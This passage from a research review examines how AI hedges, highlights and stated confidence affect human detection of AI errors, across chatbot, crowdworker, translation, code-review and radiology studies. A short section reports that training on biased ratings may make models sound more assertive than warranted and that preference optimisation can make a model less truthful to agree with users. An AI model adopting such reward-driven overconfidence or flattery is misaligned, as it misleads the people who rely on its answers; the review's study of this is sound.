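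| Reported doing their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

(The figures are estimates from several statistical models, so the two accuracies for right and wrong AI answers don't average exactly to the overall accuracy. People without AI never saw its answers, and their 58.4% shows how often they happened to reach the same one.)

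Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges lowered agreement by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. People shown first-person hedges rejected 47.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 33.0% in the unhedged group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones.

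They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People without AI got 64.7% of the same questions right, and they worked faster. Participants with AI could have ignored it and searched the web, as most people without AI did, but few reported searching.

Each of these questions had only two possible answers, so participants who rejected a wrong answer got the question right. That may be why Kim and colleagues found a gain in accuracy and Steyvers and colleagues did not, although participants in the Kim study could also look things up. Most review work is closer to the four-option case or harder, since a programmer who rejects faulty code, for example, must still write code that works.

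Participants rated the system's competence, honesty and good intentions at an average of 3.90 out of 5 without hedges and 3.86 with first-person hedges, a difference well within chance. Their willingness to depend on the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91. Measuring only the first kind of trust would not have revealed the effect on errors caught.

The researchers excluded 252 of the 656 people who completed the study, using rules they had set in advance. The rules removed 5% of the workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which is based on past performance, and 44.5% of the rest. Some of the excluded replies seem to have come from chatbots, including one about being unable to "directly access or analyze the responses of other AI systems". The results therefore describe fairly attentive people, and hedges may have less effect on people who barely read the answers.

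### Better judgement or a stricter threshold?

Kim and colleagues did not calculate d′, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, or $c$, their general readiness to accept. Both can be estimated from the reported averages. Accuracy on questions the AI got right is the share of right answers that people accepted, $H$. One minus their accuracy on the other questions is the share of wrong answers that they accepted, $F$. For the unhedged group,

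$$d' = z(0.885) - z(0.670) = 1.20 - 0.44 = 0.76.$$

The table applies the same calculation to the other groups, and separately to the hedged and unhedged answers within a group.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, all answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 | −0.67 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.9% | 56.4% | 1.31 | −0.81 |
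| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, all answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 | −0.73 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within the first-person group, d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.3 for both hedged and unhedged answers. A hedge made people less willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, but no better at judging it. However, the group was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no hedges, and this was equally true for unhedged answers.

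Those unhedged answers were identical to the ones the first group saw, yet people accepted 56.4% of the wrong ones, compared with 67.0% in the first group. If people had taken the absence of a hedge as a sign of safety, we would expect the opposite. One explanation is that a few hedges may have served as a general warning that the system could be wrong, leading people to read all of its answers more critically, not just the hedged ones.

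The behavioral data support this explanation only weakly. The first-person group reported more internet searches than the unhedged group, but the difference was not significant, and the two groups took almost the same time. Searching rose most clearly within the first-person group, from 23.0% for unhedged answers to 34.1% for hedged ones. If those extra searches were effective, d′ should have been higher for the hedged answers, but it was not.

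People's reports of their own checking are also unreliable. In the three groups with AI, participants said they used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but the software recorded a click for only 31% to 35%. Some people may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. In the impersonal group, 50 of the 94 participants never clicked a link, and 17 clicked at least one link for every question. Neither kind of hedge detectably increased clicks.

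More checking would not fully explain the results. The unhedged group's results are almost exactly what one would see if people accepted half of the AI's answers on trust and worked out the rest as well as people without AI did. They would then accept 89% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. If first-person hedges had only led people to work out 74% of the answers themselves, they would have accepted 52% of the wrong answers and 84% of the right ones. The group that saw those hedges did accept 52% of the wrong answers, but it accepted 90% of the right ones. Perhaps people in that group used the AI's explanation and links as a starting point and checked more effectively than people without AI.

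The apparent rise in d′ could also be partly chance. The split between right and wrong AI answers was exploratory, and each participant saw only about two answers of each kind (right or wrong, hedged or unhedged). Even if every decision had been independent, the two values of 1.3 would each have a margin of error of about 0.3, and the real margins are wider because the same people made repeated decisions about the same eight questions. A hedge could have raised d′ by 0.4 for the hedged answer and easily gone unnoticed. The d′ of a group's average is also not the same as the average of its members' d′, since a group can include both careful checkers and people who accept everything.

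An experiment to settle the matter would need to ask each person many more questions and count the sources each person opened. It would also need a group that saw one general warning at the start and no hedges afterwards. If that group did as well as the first-person group, there would be little reason to think that hedging individual answers had helped.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim and colleagues got the idea of comparing first-person and impersonal hedges from a marketing study by Oba and Berger, who found that people are more persuasive when they hedge with "I feel like" than with "It feels like". In a chatbot's answer, the first person seemed to strengthen a warning, and Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones. They also caution against using the first person to express confidence, because it might strengthen unjustified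 claims too.

The evidence that the two wordings have different effects is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Accuracy was 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with impersonal ones, but when compared directly, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or agreement. In the same comparison, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to depend on the system.

The comparison within each group shows the opposite pattern. An impersonal hedge reduced agreement with the answer it was attached to by 13.8 points, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge reduced it by 6.1 points, which was not significant. First-person hedges may have made people more careful with the system as a whole, while impersonal hedges may have made them more wary of particular answers.

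Participants' explanations partly fit this reading. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). Someone who blames the system rather than the question has a reason to doubt its other answers. A few participants gave explanations that might not lead anyone to check, such as that the hedging was meant to make the system seem more human or to avoid liability.

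### Random hedges and an unusually poor AI

People accepted fewer right answers when those answers were hedged, 83.1% against 94.8% in the impersonal group. A participant who knew that the hedges were random would have ignored them. Because they were random, the experiment can't show how much people would gain from hedges that a model attaches mainly to its mistakes.

The results allow a guess at how much hedging could help at best. If a model hedged every wrong answer and no right one, and people responded to each hedge as they did in the experiment, they would still accept about half of the wrong answers. With first-person hedges, they would accept 92.9% of the right answers and reject 52.0% of the wrong ones. With impersonal hedges, they would accept 94.8% of the right answers and reject 48.0% of the wrong ones. People might react more strongly once they noticed that the model hedged only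 wrong answers.

The randomly placed hedges in these experiments may fairly approximate those of a model like GPT-5, whose hedges barely predicted its errors in Tao and colleagues' test.

The finding that people did best without AI depends heavily on the AI's error rate. If a share $a$ of the AI's answers were right and acceptance rates stayed the same as in the experiment, the unhedged group's expected accuracy would be $0.885a + 0.330(1-a)$, and that of people without AI would be $0.779a + 0.647(1-a)$. The two are equal when $a$ is 75%. The group that saw first-person hedges would match people without AI when $a$ is 58%.

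| Share of AI answers that are right | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 69% | 71% |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 83% | 86% | 77% |

If the AI were right 90% of the time, access to it would clearly help, and hedges would add about three points of accuracy instead of eight. The calculation assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, which is doubtful because people who see fewer errors usually become less watchful. It also relies on how difficult the eight questions were. People without AI did better on the ones the AI got right, which suggests that those were easier.

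Leaning towards acceptance also does less harm in that case. All the groups with AI had a negative $c$, which is a mistake when half the answers are wrong and the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If 90% of the answers were right, the best $c$ for someone with a d′ of 1.24 would be about −1.8, so the first-person group, at −0.67, would be rejecting too many answers.

The models in both sets of experiments are now old. People's reactions to the words "I'm not sure" probably depend little on which model produced them, but newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and the remaining ones may be harder for a non-expert to spot. The participants' experience is also dated. In September 2023, Kim and colleagues' participants reported using language models between one and four times a month on average. Someone who now reads hedged answers every day may react less to the hedges,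 or may have learned which ones to take seriously.

### Medium hedging in a word game

An experiment that tests only one strength of hedge cannot show whether a weaker or stronger one would work better. *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) compared low, medium and high levels of expressed uncertainty. In the study, 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing words from hints, with simulated help from a language model, and different people saw different levels. The medium level led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the help was accurate.

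The result is partly plausible. Steyvers and colleagues found that belief in an answer falls steadily as its hedges get stronger, but performance need not change in the same way. Players may accept poor suggestions when they see no doubt, and reject good ones when they see strong doubt about everything.

Surprisingly, medium hedging was best at every level of accuracy. Under signal detection theory, a player should accept suggestions more readily from an assistant that is usually right, so the best amount of hedging should fall as accuracy rises. Medium hedging may have read most naturally, but that would explain the higher trust and satisfaction more easily than the better performance.

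Even if the finding holds up, developers could not use it to decide which answers to hedge. A model that sounded moderately unsure about everything might put readers in a sensible frame of mind, but it would not help them find errors any more than the constant model in the ten-answer example. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, but they also advise developers to put accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks or weak models. The number of words guessed also does not show whether players caught more of the assistant's mistakes or used more of its good suggestions.

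### Hedges next to citations

Many chatbots cite sources, which can make an answer seem well supported even when nobody opens them. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park for a workshop in November 2025, tested whether a hedge leads people to check the source. Participants saw trivia answers from a version of ChatGPT, with or without "I'm not sure". They could press a button to view the source but could not search elsewhere. Half of the sources supported the answer, and the other half were working links to unrelated material.

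Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the unhedged ones. After opening the source, they accepted about 58% of the answers that matched it and 16% of those that did not. If these figures are reliable, hedging more than doubled the rate of checking, and people acted on what they found. That effect on checking would be much larger than the one Kim and colleagues saw, perhaps because participants could open the source with one button and had no other evidence.

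The figures come from only six people, however, and the paper reports no significance tests. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. People accepted 55% of the answers with an unrelated source, or about 66 of 120. They opened the source for 64 of these answers and accepted about ten of those, so they must have accepted practically all of the 56 whose source they had not opened. By the same arithmetic, they accepted only about 62% of the answers whose matching source they had not opened. It is hard to see why a source that people had not opened should affect acceptance this much, or why a matching one should lower it.

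An answer can be correct even if its linked source does not match it, so someone who checks the link carefully may reject a correct answer. Half of the model's answers were right, but the paper does not report how many right and wrong answers people accepted. The study is therefore best read as a reason to run a larger one that reports acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

A hedge at the start of an answer does not show the reader which part is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) examine how the level of detail at which a system shows uncertainty affects how people check its answers.

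### Hedged answers in real conversations

People in an experiment know that someone is watching how they treat the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied saved conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, up to October 2025. They looked at 368,644 user replies to claims or recommendations that could be checked. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer by carrying on, checking it by asking something like "Are you sure?", or challenging it by saying that it was wrong.

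Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. They generally did both more often when an answer contained hedges, and also when it had certain other features, such as references to research or experts. Hedges were the only one of the 11 features with a detectable overall link to checking rather than challenging, and the link was small. The same pattern appeared in conversations about technical help. For example, a user with a broken printer might respond to a hedged diagnosis by asking a further question rather than objecting.

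These associations don't show that hedges caused people to check. Models may hedge more on difficult questions, and people would ask more follow-ups on those anyway. Biswas and Lin compared conversations on similar topics with similar models and answer lengths, but this can't fully account for difficulty. The records also don't show whether the answers were right, so the study can't establish whether users checked the answers that needed checking.

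Chat records may miss the most useful kind of checking, which is looking up the answer elsewhere. A person who reads "I'm not sure", checks another site and then continues the chat is counted as accepting the answer, and a person who leaves to check and never returns doesn't appear at all. Asking the same model "Are you sure?" is a weaker check because the reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

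Many users also had no links to follow. About 32% of the answers referred generally to research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written web address, though some platforms kept sources in separate fields that the saved records don't always include. Participants in the medical and citation experiments received links with the answers. A hedge gives readers a reason to check an answer, but without a source they have to find the evidence themselves.

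## Studies of people whose task is to check AI output

Some people check AI output as a task, whereas most chatbot users check answers only in the course of doing something else. Crowdworkers mark errors in model responses so that developers can compare and train models, translators correct machine translations, and programmers decide whether generated code is fit to use. These reviewers expect errors and have a reason to look for them, and researchers can count how many they find. In one experiment with crowdworkers, researchers varied how sure the text sounded. In experiments with translators and programmers, researchers left the text unchanged and highlighted words likely to be wrong, which conveys uncertainty without a hedge.

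### Crowdworkers marking errors in assertive text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from people who are looking for them. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some outputs followed an instruction to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and others an instruction to write authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked each text for seven kinds of error, including factual errors and inconsistencies (places where the text misrepresented the material in the request). The researchers also marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The table gives the share of texts with an error, excluding refusals.

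| Instruction | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, workers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The workers marked factual errors most often in the cautious texts and least often in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. Even if all their marks were correct, the workers found at most 57% of the factual errors in the cautious texts, 21% in the texts written without an instruction, and 9% in the assertive texts.

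This doesn't establish that the workers were better at telling right from wrong when the text sounded unsure, because they may only have been readier to mark hesitant text as wrong. Their totals would match the table if, for example, their sensitivity (d′) was 0.5 for both tones and they marked 6% of the correct cautious texts and 1.4% of the correct assertive ones as wrong. They would then have caught about 15% of the errors in the cautious texts and 4% of those in the assertive texts. Separating the two explanations would require knowing which individual texts the workers marked correctly.

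Another result in the paper makes a shift in criterion plausible. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers a response the model had written for a different request. Workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though answering a different request doesn't make a response less true. Their bad general impression of the response seems to have affected their judgement of its facts.

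The instructions changed more than the tone, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hedges. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The estimates of the true error rates are rough. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of 59, 48 and 57 texts, with factual errors in 12, 6 and 14 of them, so the true rates for cautious and assertive texts may not differ at all. The workers still marked errors three times as often in the cautious texts as in the assertive ones.

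Working conditions probably contributed to the low totals. The researchers told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 for each pair of texts. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. The researchers also combined several workers' marks by taking the most common one, so the count could miss an error that only one person noticed. Better-paid reviewers with more time might depend less on tone.

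### From biased ratings to assertive models

Developers use ratings like these to train the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters overlook errors in assertive text, the reward model can learn to give assertive text higher scores, and the language model can then raise its score by sounding more assertive.

A developer who trained a model to minimise the factual errors that workers mark would prefer the assertive style (2.2% marked) to the cautious one (7.1%). By the researchers' estimates, that choice would roughly double the number of texts with a real error, even though the workers had been asked specifically about facts.

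In practice, developers often collect a single score for overall quality, which captures factual errors even less well. Hosking and colleagues had some workers score 900 outputs from 1 to 5 and others mark the errors in them. Refusals lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies affected it much less. In the experiment on tone, quality scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The researchers note that the direction of cause is unclear, since a good answer may also seem more assertive. Raters can also overlook errors. In a study by Kabir and colleagues that the researchers cite, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

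Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, a commercial model from Cohere. At the same quality score, people rated Llama 2 as more assertive. But the models differ in size and training data, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, though by another method, so it is hard to tell whether training on ratings caused the difference. The researchers leave a comparison of models with the same starting point to later work.

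In later work, Zhou and others found that reward models scored hedged statements negatively, which supports the idea that raters' preference for assertive text carries over into rewards. Sharma and colleagues found that optimising a model for human preferences can also make it less truthful in order to agree with the user. However, Damani and colleagues' model stated near-total confidence after training that rewarded only correctness, so overconfidence can persist without biased raters. A full test would be to train copies of one model on ratings with and without the preference for assertive text, then compare their wording and errors.

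### Translators and highlighted words

Professional translators often edit a machine's translation instead of starting from scratch. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether highlighting doubtful words helps them. They recruited 42 professionals who translate from English into Italian or Dutch. Six prepared reference edits, 12 judged the finished translations, and the other 24 did the editing that the experiment compared. These 24 worked on the same biomedical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,800 words in the main task, with one of four displays:

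- no highlights;
- "oracle" highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed;
- highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on human error annotations;
- highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty.

The researchers produced the last kind of highlight by scoring each translation ten times with random parts of the network switched off, then marking the words whose probability varied most. This variation is a measure of internal confidence. Before computing the highlights, they also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as changing "no significant differences" to "significant differences".

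The table shows how many planted errors each display highlighted and how many the translators corrected. It also gives the average number of major errors left in a sample of 148 passages after editing. Before editing, the sample contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

| Display | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
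|---|---|---|---|---|
| no highlights | none | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| oracle | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| trained error detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Translators who saw highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors. The uncertainty display highlighted all of these errors, yet translators left 40% of them in place. Highlighting an error evidently doesn't ensure that a reviewer will correct it. She may not recognise the error, or she may have stopped taking the highlights seriously.

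The figures for the trained detector allow a rough check on reliance, the tendency to skip precautions when no warning appears. Six planted errors were highlighted in both languages. Translators who saw the highlights corrected 78% of these errors, compared with 61% for the group without highlights. For the three errors highlighted in neither language, the rates were 36% and 39%, respectively. On this evidence, the highlights helped where they appeared and did little harm elsewhere, but the comparison for unhighlighted errors includes only 18 decisions in each group.

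When all major errors are counted, the benefit disappears. Across the two languages, translators without highlights left 43 major errors, those with the trained detector left 58, and those with the uncertainty display left 60. Even the group with oracle highlights left 38, doing much better than the unaided group in Italian but worse in Dutch. One reason for the difference may be that the planted errors were unusually easy to detect automatically. The researchers inserted words that the translation model had not chosen. Models often assign low probability to such words, but sometimes assign high probability to their own mistakes.

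How much the translators edited also differed by language. In Italian, those with highlights changed 12% to 16% of the text, and those without changed 5%. In Dutch, the figures were 9% to 11% with highlights and 14% without. Italian translators who saw the uncertainty display edited 25% of the text it highlighted, while those without highlights edited 11% of the same text. In Dutch, the figures were 20% and 22%. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. With only three translators for each display in each language, the difference could also come from a few people who edit lightly or heavily. The researchers balanced the groups for speed but not for how much each translator tends to edit.

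None of the displays consistently made translators faster, and speed varied far more between translators than between displays. Each translator also did a later task without highlights. Compared with that task, two thirds of translators were slower with highlights on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster with highlights on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. This may be because translators stop to look up highlighted medical terms but can fix an awkward phrase in a post immediately.

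Most translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found them distracting because the highlighted words were often correct. Some noticed that some errors were not highlighted, and went back to checking every sentence. That is a reasonable response to an unreliable signal if the reviewer has enough time, and it may explain why translators caught unhighlighted errors no less often. Neither the questionnaire nor the planted errors alone would have shown an employer the full result, which was a gain on planted errors but no overall gain.

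### Programmers and two meanings of uncertainty

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when programmers see a model's token probabilities. A low probability can mean that a word is probably wrong, or that several words would have worked equally well. For example, a model naming a variable might give "total", "result" and "count" a probability of 33% each, though all three are correct. Conversely, a model that has begun a function in the syntax of the wrong programming language may give high probability to more of the same syntax, and every line of it will be wrong.

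A programmer wants to know which parts of the code she will have to change. To approximate this, the researchers had nine programmers correct code that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had written for a handful of simple tasks, with six people working on each task. The researchers then highlighted any token that at least four of the six had edited. For comparison, they made a second version that highlighted tokens with a probability below about 69%, a threshold they chose so that both versions highlighted roughly 200 characters across the three tasks in the main study.

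The two versions highlighted very different parts of the code. In one task, the program had to convert a number to base 7, and the code's only visible fault was an extra "0" at the end of every result. The edit-based version highlighted only that "0". The probability-based version highlighted ordinary, correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model could have continued in several ways.

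Thirty other programmers then did three tasks each, one with each kind of highlight and one with none, and had up to ten minutes per task. They could run a set of tests on their code at any point.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
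| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Same tokens left unchanged by people who saw no highlights | | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones. They also added significantly less code with edit-based highlights than with no highlights, but the time they saved fell just short of significance. The differences in tests passed look large but were not significant. The time limit makes both results harder to interpret, because 70% of attempts with no highlights or with probability-based ones ran out of time, compared with 44% of those with edit-based highlights.

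Highlighting tokens because of their low probability hardly changed what programmers did with them. Programmers left 74% of these tokens alone, compared with 77% of the same tokens among people who couldn't see the highlights. One participant reported ignoring the highlights completely because there were so many. Edit-based highlights did change behaviour, with programmers changing 65% of the highlighted tokens, compared with 47% when they had no highlights.

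In the base 7 task, a good signal may also have led some people to stop too early. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass every test, but the code still failed in one special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted this incomplete fix, about the same proportion as in the other groups (three of ten and two of eleven). They took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for people with probability-based highlights and 7.5 for people with none. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of overreliance, though the eight people who submitted the fix are too few to tell.

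The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key because they came from people who had corrected the same code. Developers have no such record for code that a model has just written. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose predicting edits from large logs of programmers' changes, but they did not test a general system that does this. Their experiment therefore shows the value of highlighting real errors, but a tool would still have to find those errors in new code.

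A hedge could fail the same way as the probability-based highlights. If a model outputs "I'm not sure" because there were five correct ways to write the program, a reviewer will waste time on the warning. Measures that sample several answers and compare their meanings, as Ghosh and colleagues did, avoid some of this confusion. Participants also wanted to know what was wrong with a highlighted token, and whether to delete it, add to it or rewrite the line.

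### Clinicians, lawyers, moderators and code reviewers

No published experiment appears to have varied a language model's hedges for professional clinicians, lawyers, content moderators or code reviewers and then counted the errors they caught. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the closest hypothesis in medicine, that fluent and assured language makes automation bias more likely. The review calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested the hypothesis directly.

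Existing studies with clinicians address related but different questions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 16 cases each, first alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, which implies that the physicians corrected about 110 of the 736 responses and changed a little over 20 from right to wrong. Because each physician answered alone first, the study could measure separately how often they adopted correct advice and how often they resisted incorrect advice.

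The physicians also judged whether the sources cited with each answer supported it, and the researchers analysed both kinds of reliance by that judgement. A citation works somewhat like a strengthener ("I am sure that") because it gives readers a reason to accept an answer. But the main comparison was between having the model and not having it, so it can't show what would have happened if the model had expressed doubt about its weaker answers.

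In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper gives possible reasons, including that a recommendation may seem plausible, save effort or be hard to verify independently. If participants accepted recommendations to save effort or because they were hard to verify, a hedge might lower trust further without changing the decision.

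In *Physicians' acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, physicians in gynaecological oncology rated a clear statement of the system's uncertainty as a highly important form of quality control. This suggests that physicians would want such statements, but it doesn't show how they would act on them. Their ratings may not predict that, since most of the translators said that the highlights had not helped them find errors, although those with highlights corrected more of the planted ones.

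### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Records from live work can show how much checking people do outside experiments. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

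In the tenth month after the announcement, output per developer was nearly twice its earlier level. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The added pull requests were also larger, so each took more work to check properly.

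Developers did not reverse merged changes more often than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. The AI-written code may have been good enough to need less checking, and automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The lost review may still have done harm, because reversals and fixes count only the errors that someone notices, and people may notice fewer errors when fewer of them read the code. A security hole or a rarely used function that gives wrong results can stay in place for longer than the study lasted.

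The company was also unusually favourable to AI. It paid for the tools without limiting their use, and He and colleagues regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. Review changed as AI use spread, but the researchers make causal claims only about the effect on output.

Records from open-source projects, where anyone can read the pull requests, mostly point the same way.

- *AI research software.* According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, a rate that held steady. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. When the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, this gap disappeared, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific contributors accounted for it.
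- *Types of change.* *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. For changes by AI agents, the unreviewed share was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. For changes by people, it stayed between 8% and 14%.
- *Unfamiliar contributors.* In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

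The differences between types of change are the most relevant to hedging. They suggest that projects already choose which AI-written changes to examine based on apparent risk. For example, they accept new tests, which seem harmless, but pay more attention to bug fixes. A hedge would add useful information only if it helped to separate good changes from bad ones of the same type.

These records don't measure hedging, so they can't show whether reviewers read a change more closely when its description expressed doubt. However, they show that a reviewer with twice the load has about half as long for each change, which leaves little time to follow up on a warning.

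### How researchers check code written by AI

Scientists who write their own software often have no colleague to review it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 survey accounts from July and August 2025. Researchers described one recent use of an AI tool and how they decided the result was acceptable, and many mentioned more than one method of checking. Nearly all respondents were in the United States, most were at universities, and their median programming experience was six years.

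| Method of checking | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| ran the code | 52.8% |
| inspected its output | 22.5% |
| read the code | 19.4% |
| looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| relied on domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| used automated tests | 2.8% |
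| had another person check it | 2.0% |

Running code reveals errors that stop the program, but it often misses the kind that worries scientists most, such as a statistical routine that runs but gives a wrong number. Of the 88 people who had used AI to fix a bug, 31 said that running the code was their only check. Some respondents tested the code on small data sets with known answers. One admitted reading less of the code as a project grew longer and more complicated.

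The researchers sorted the accounts into 12 methods, none of which was going by how sure the AI sounded. People may not notice that a confident tone influences them, or may not consider relying on it a method worth reporting. The tools may also have rarely expressed doubt about their code. The survey recorded what people remembered doing, not what the AI had written, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

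Respondents' confidence in their own checking was not reliably linked to the methods they reported using. It rose with their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. Programmers with up to about four years of experience tended to be more confident in the tool than in themselves, while more experienced programmers tended to be more confident in themselves. Novices may therefore be the most likely to take a tool's stated confidence at face value, though they would also gain the most from an accurate warning. O'Brien and colleagues did not test how accurate the respondents' checks were.

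### What a field trial would need

No published field trial appears to have tested hedges in a live review queue. Such a trial would randomly assign outputs to be reviewed with or without the model's hedges, and later establish which outputs were wrong. By a rough calculation, large organisations review enough outputs to run one. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one Sarti and colleagues found for planted errors, from 44% caught to 60%, researchers would need about 150 reviews of faulty outputs in each group. If one output in 20 is faulty, each group would need 3,000 outputs, or 6,000 in total. The company that He and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 pull requests in an average month.

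A study would need more faulty outputs if the same reviewers made repeated decisions, and many more if the effect were smaller. Detecting an improvement from 44% to 48% would take about 16 times as many faulty outputs. The greater difficulty is finding out which outputs were wrong. Someone would have to check a random sample of the accepted ones thoroughly, including those without a hedge, because ordinary records don't show errors that everybody missed. Planting known errors takes less work, but the translation experiment suggests that reviewers and machines may catch planted errors more easily than a model's own.

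## Human-factors experiments: automation bias and machines that report their confidence

Human-factors researchers simulate an alarm, a diagnostic aid or a mission planner and record what people do with its advice. They decide in advance when the advice will be wrong, so they know which errors people should catch. Few of these machines write prose, but the experiments can show how strongly wrong advice sways people who know the task, and whether it sways them less when the machine reports its confidence.

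### How far wrong advice sways radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

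Across all 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists were therefore right about 62% of the time. They would have been right 70% of the time if they had copied every suggestion.

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

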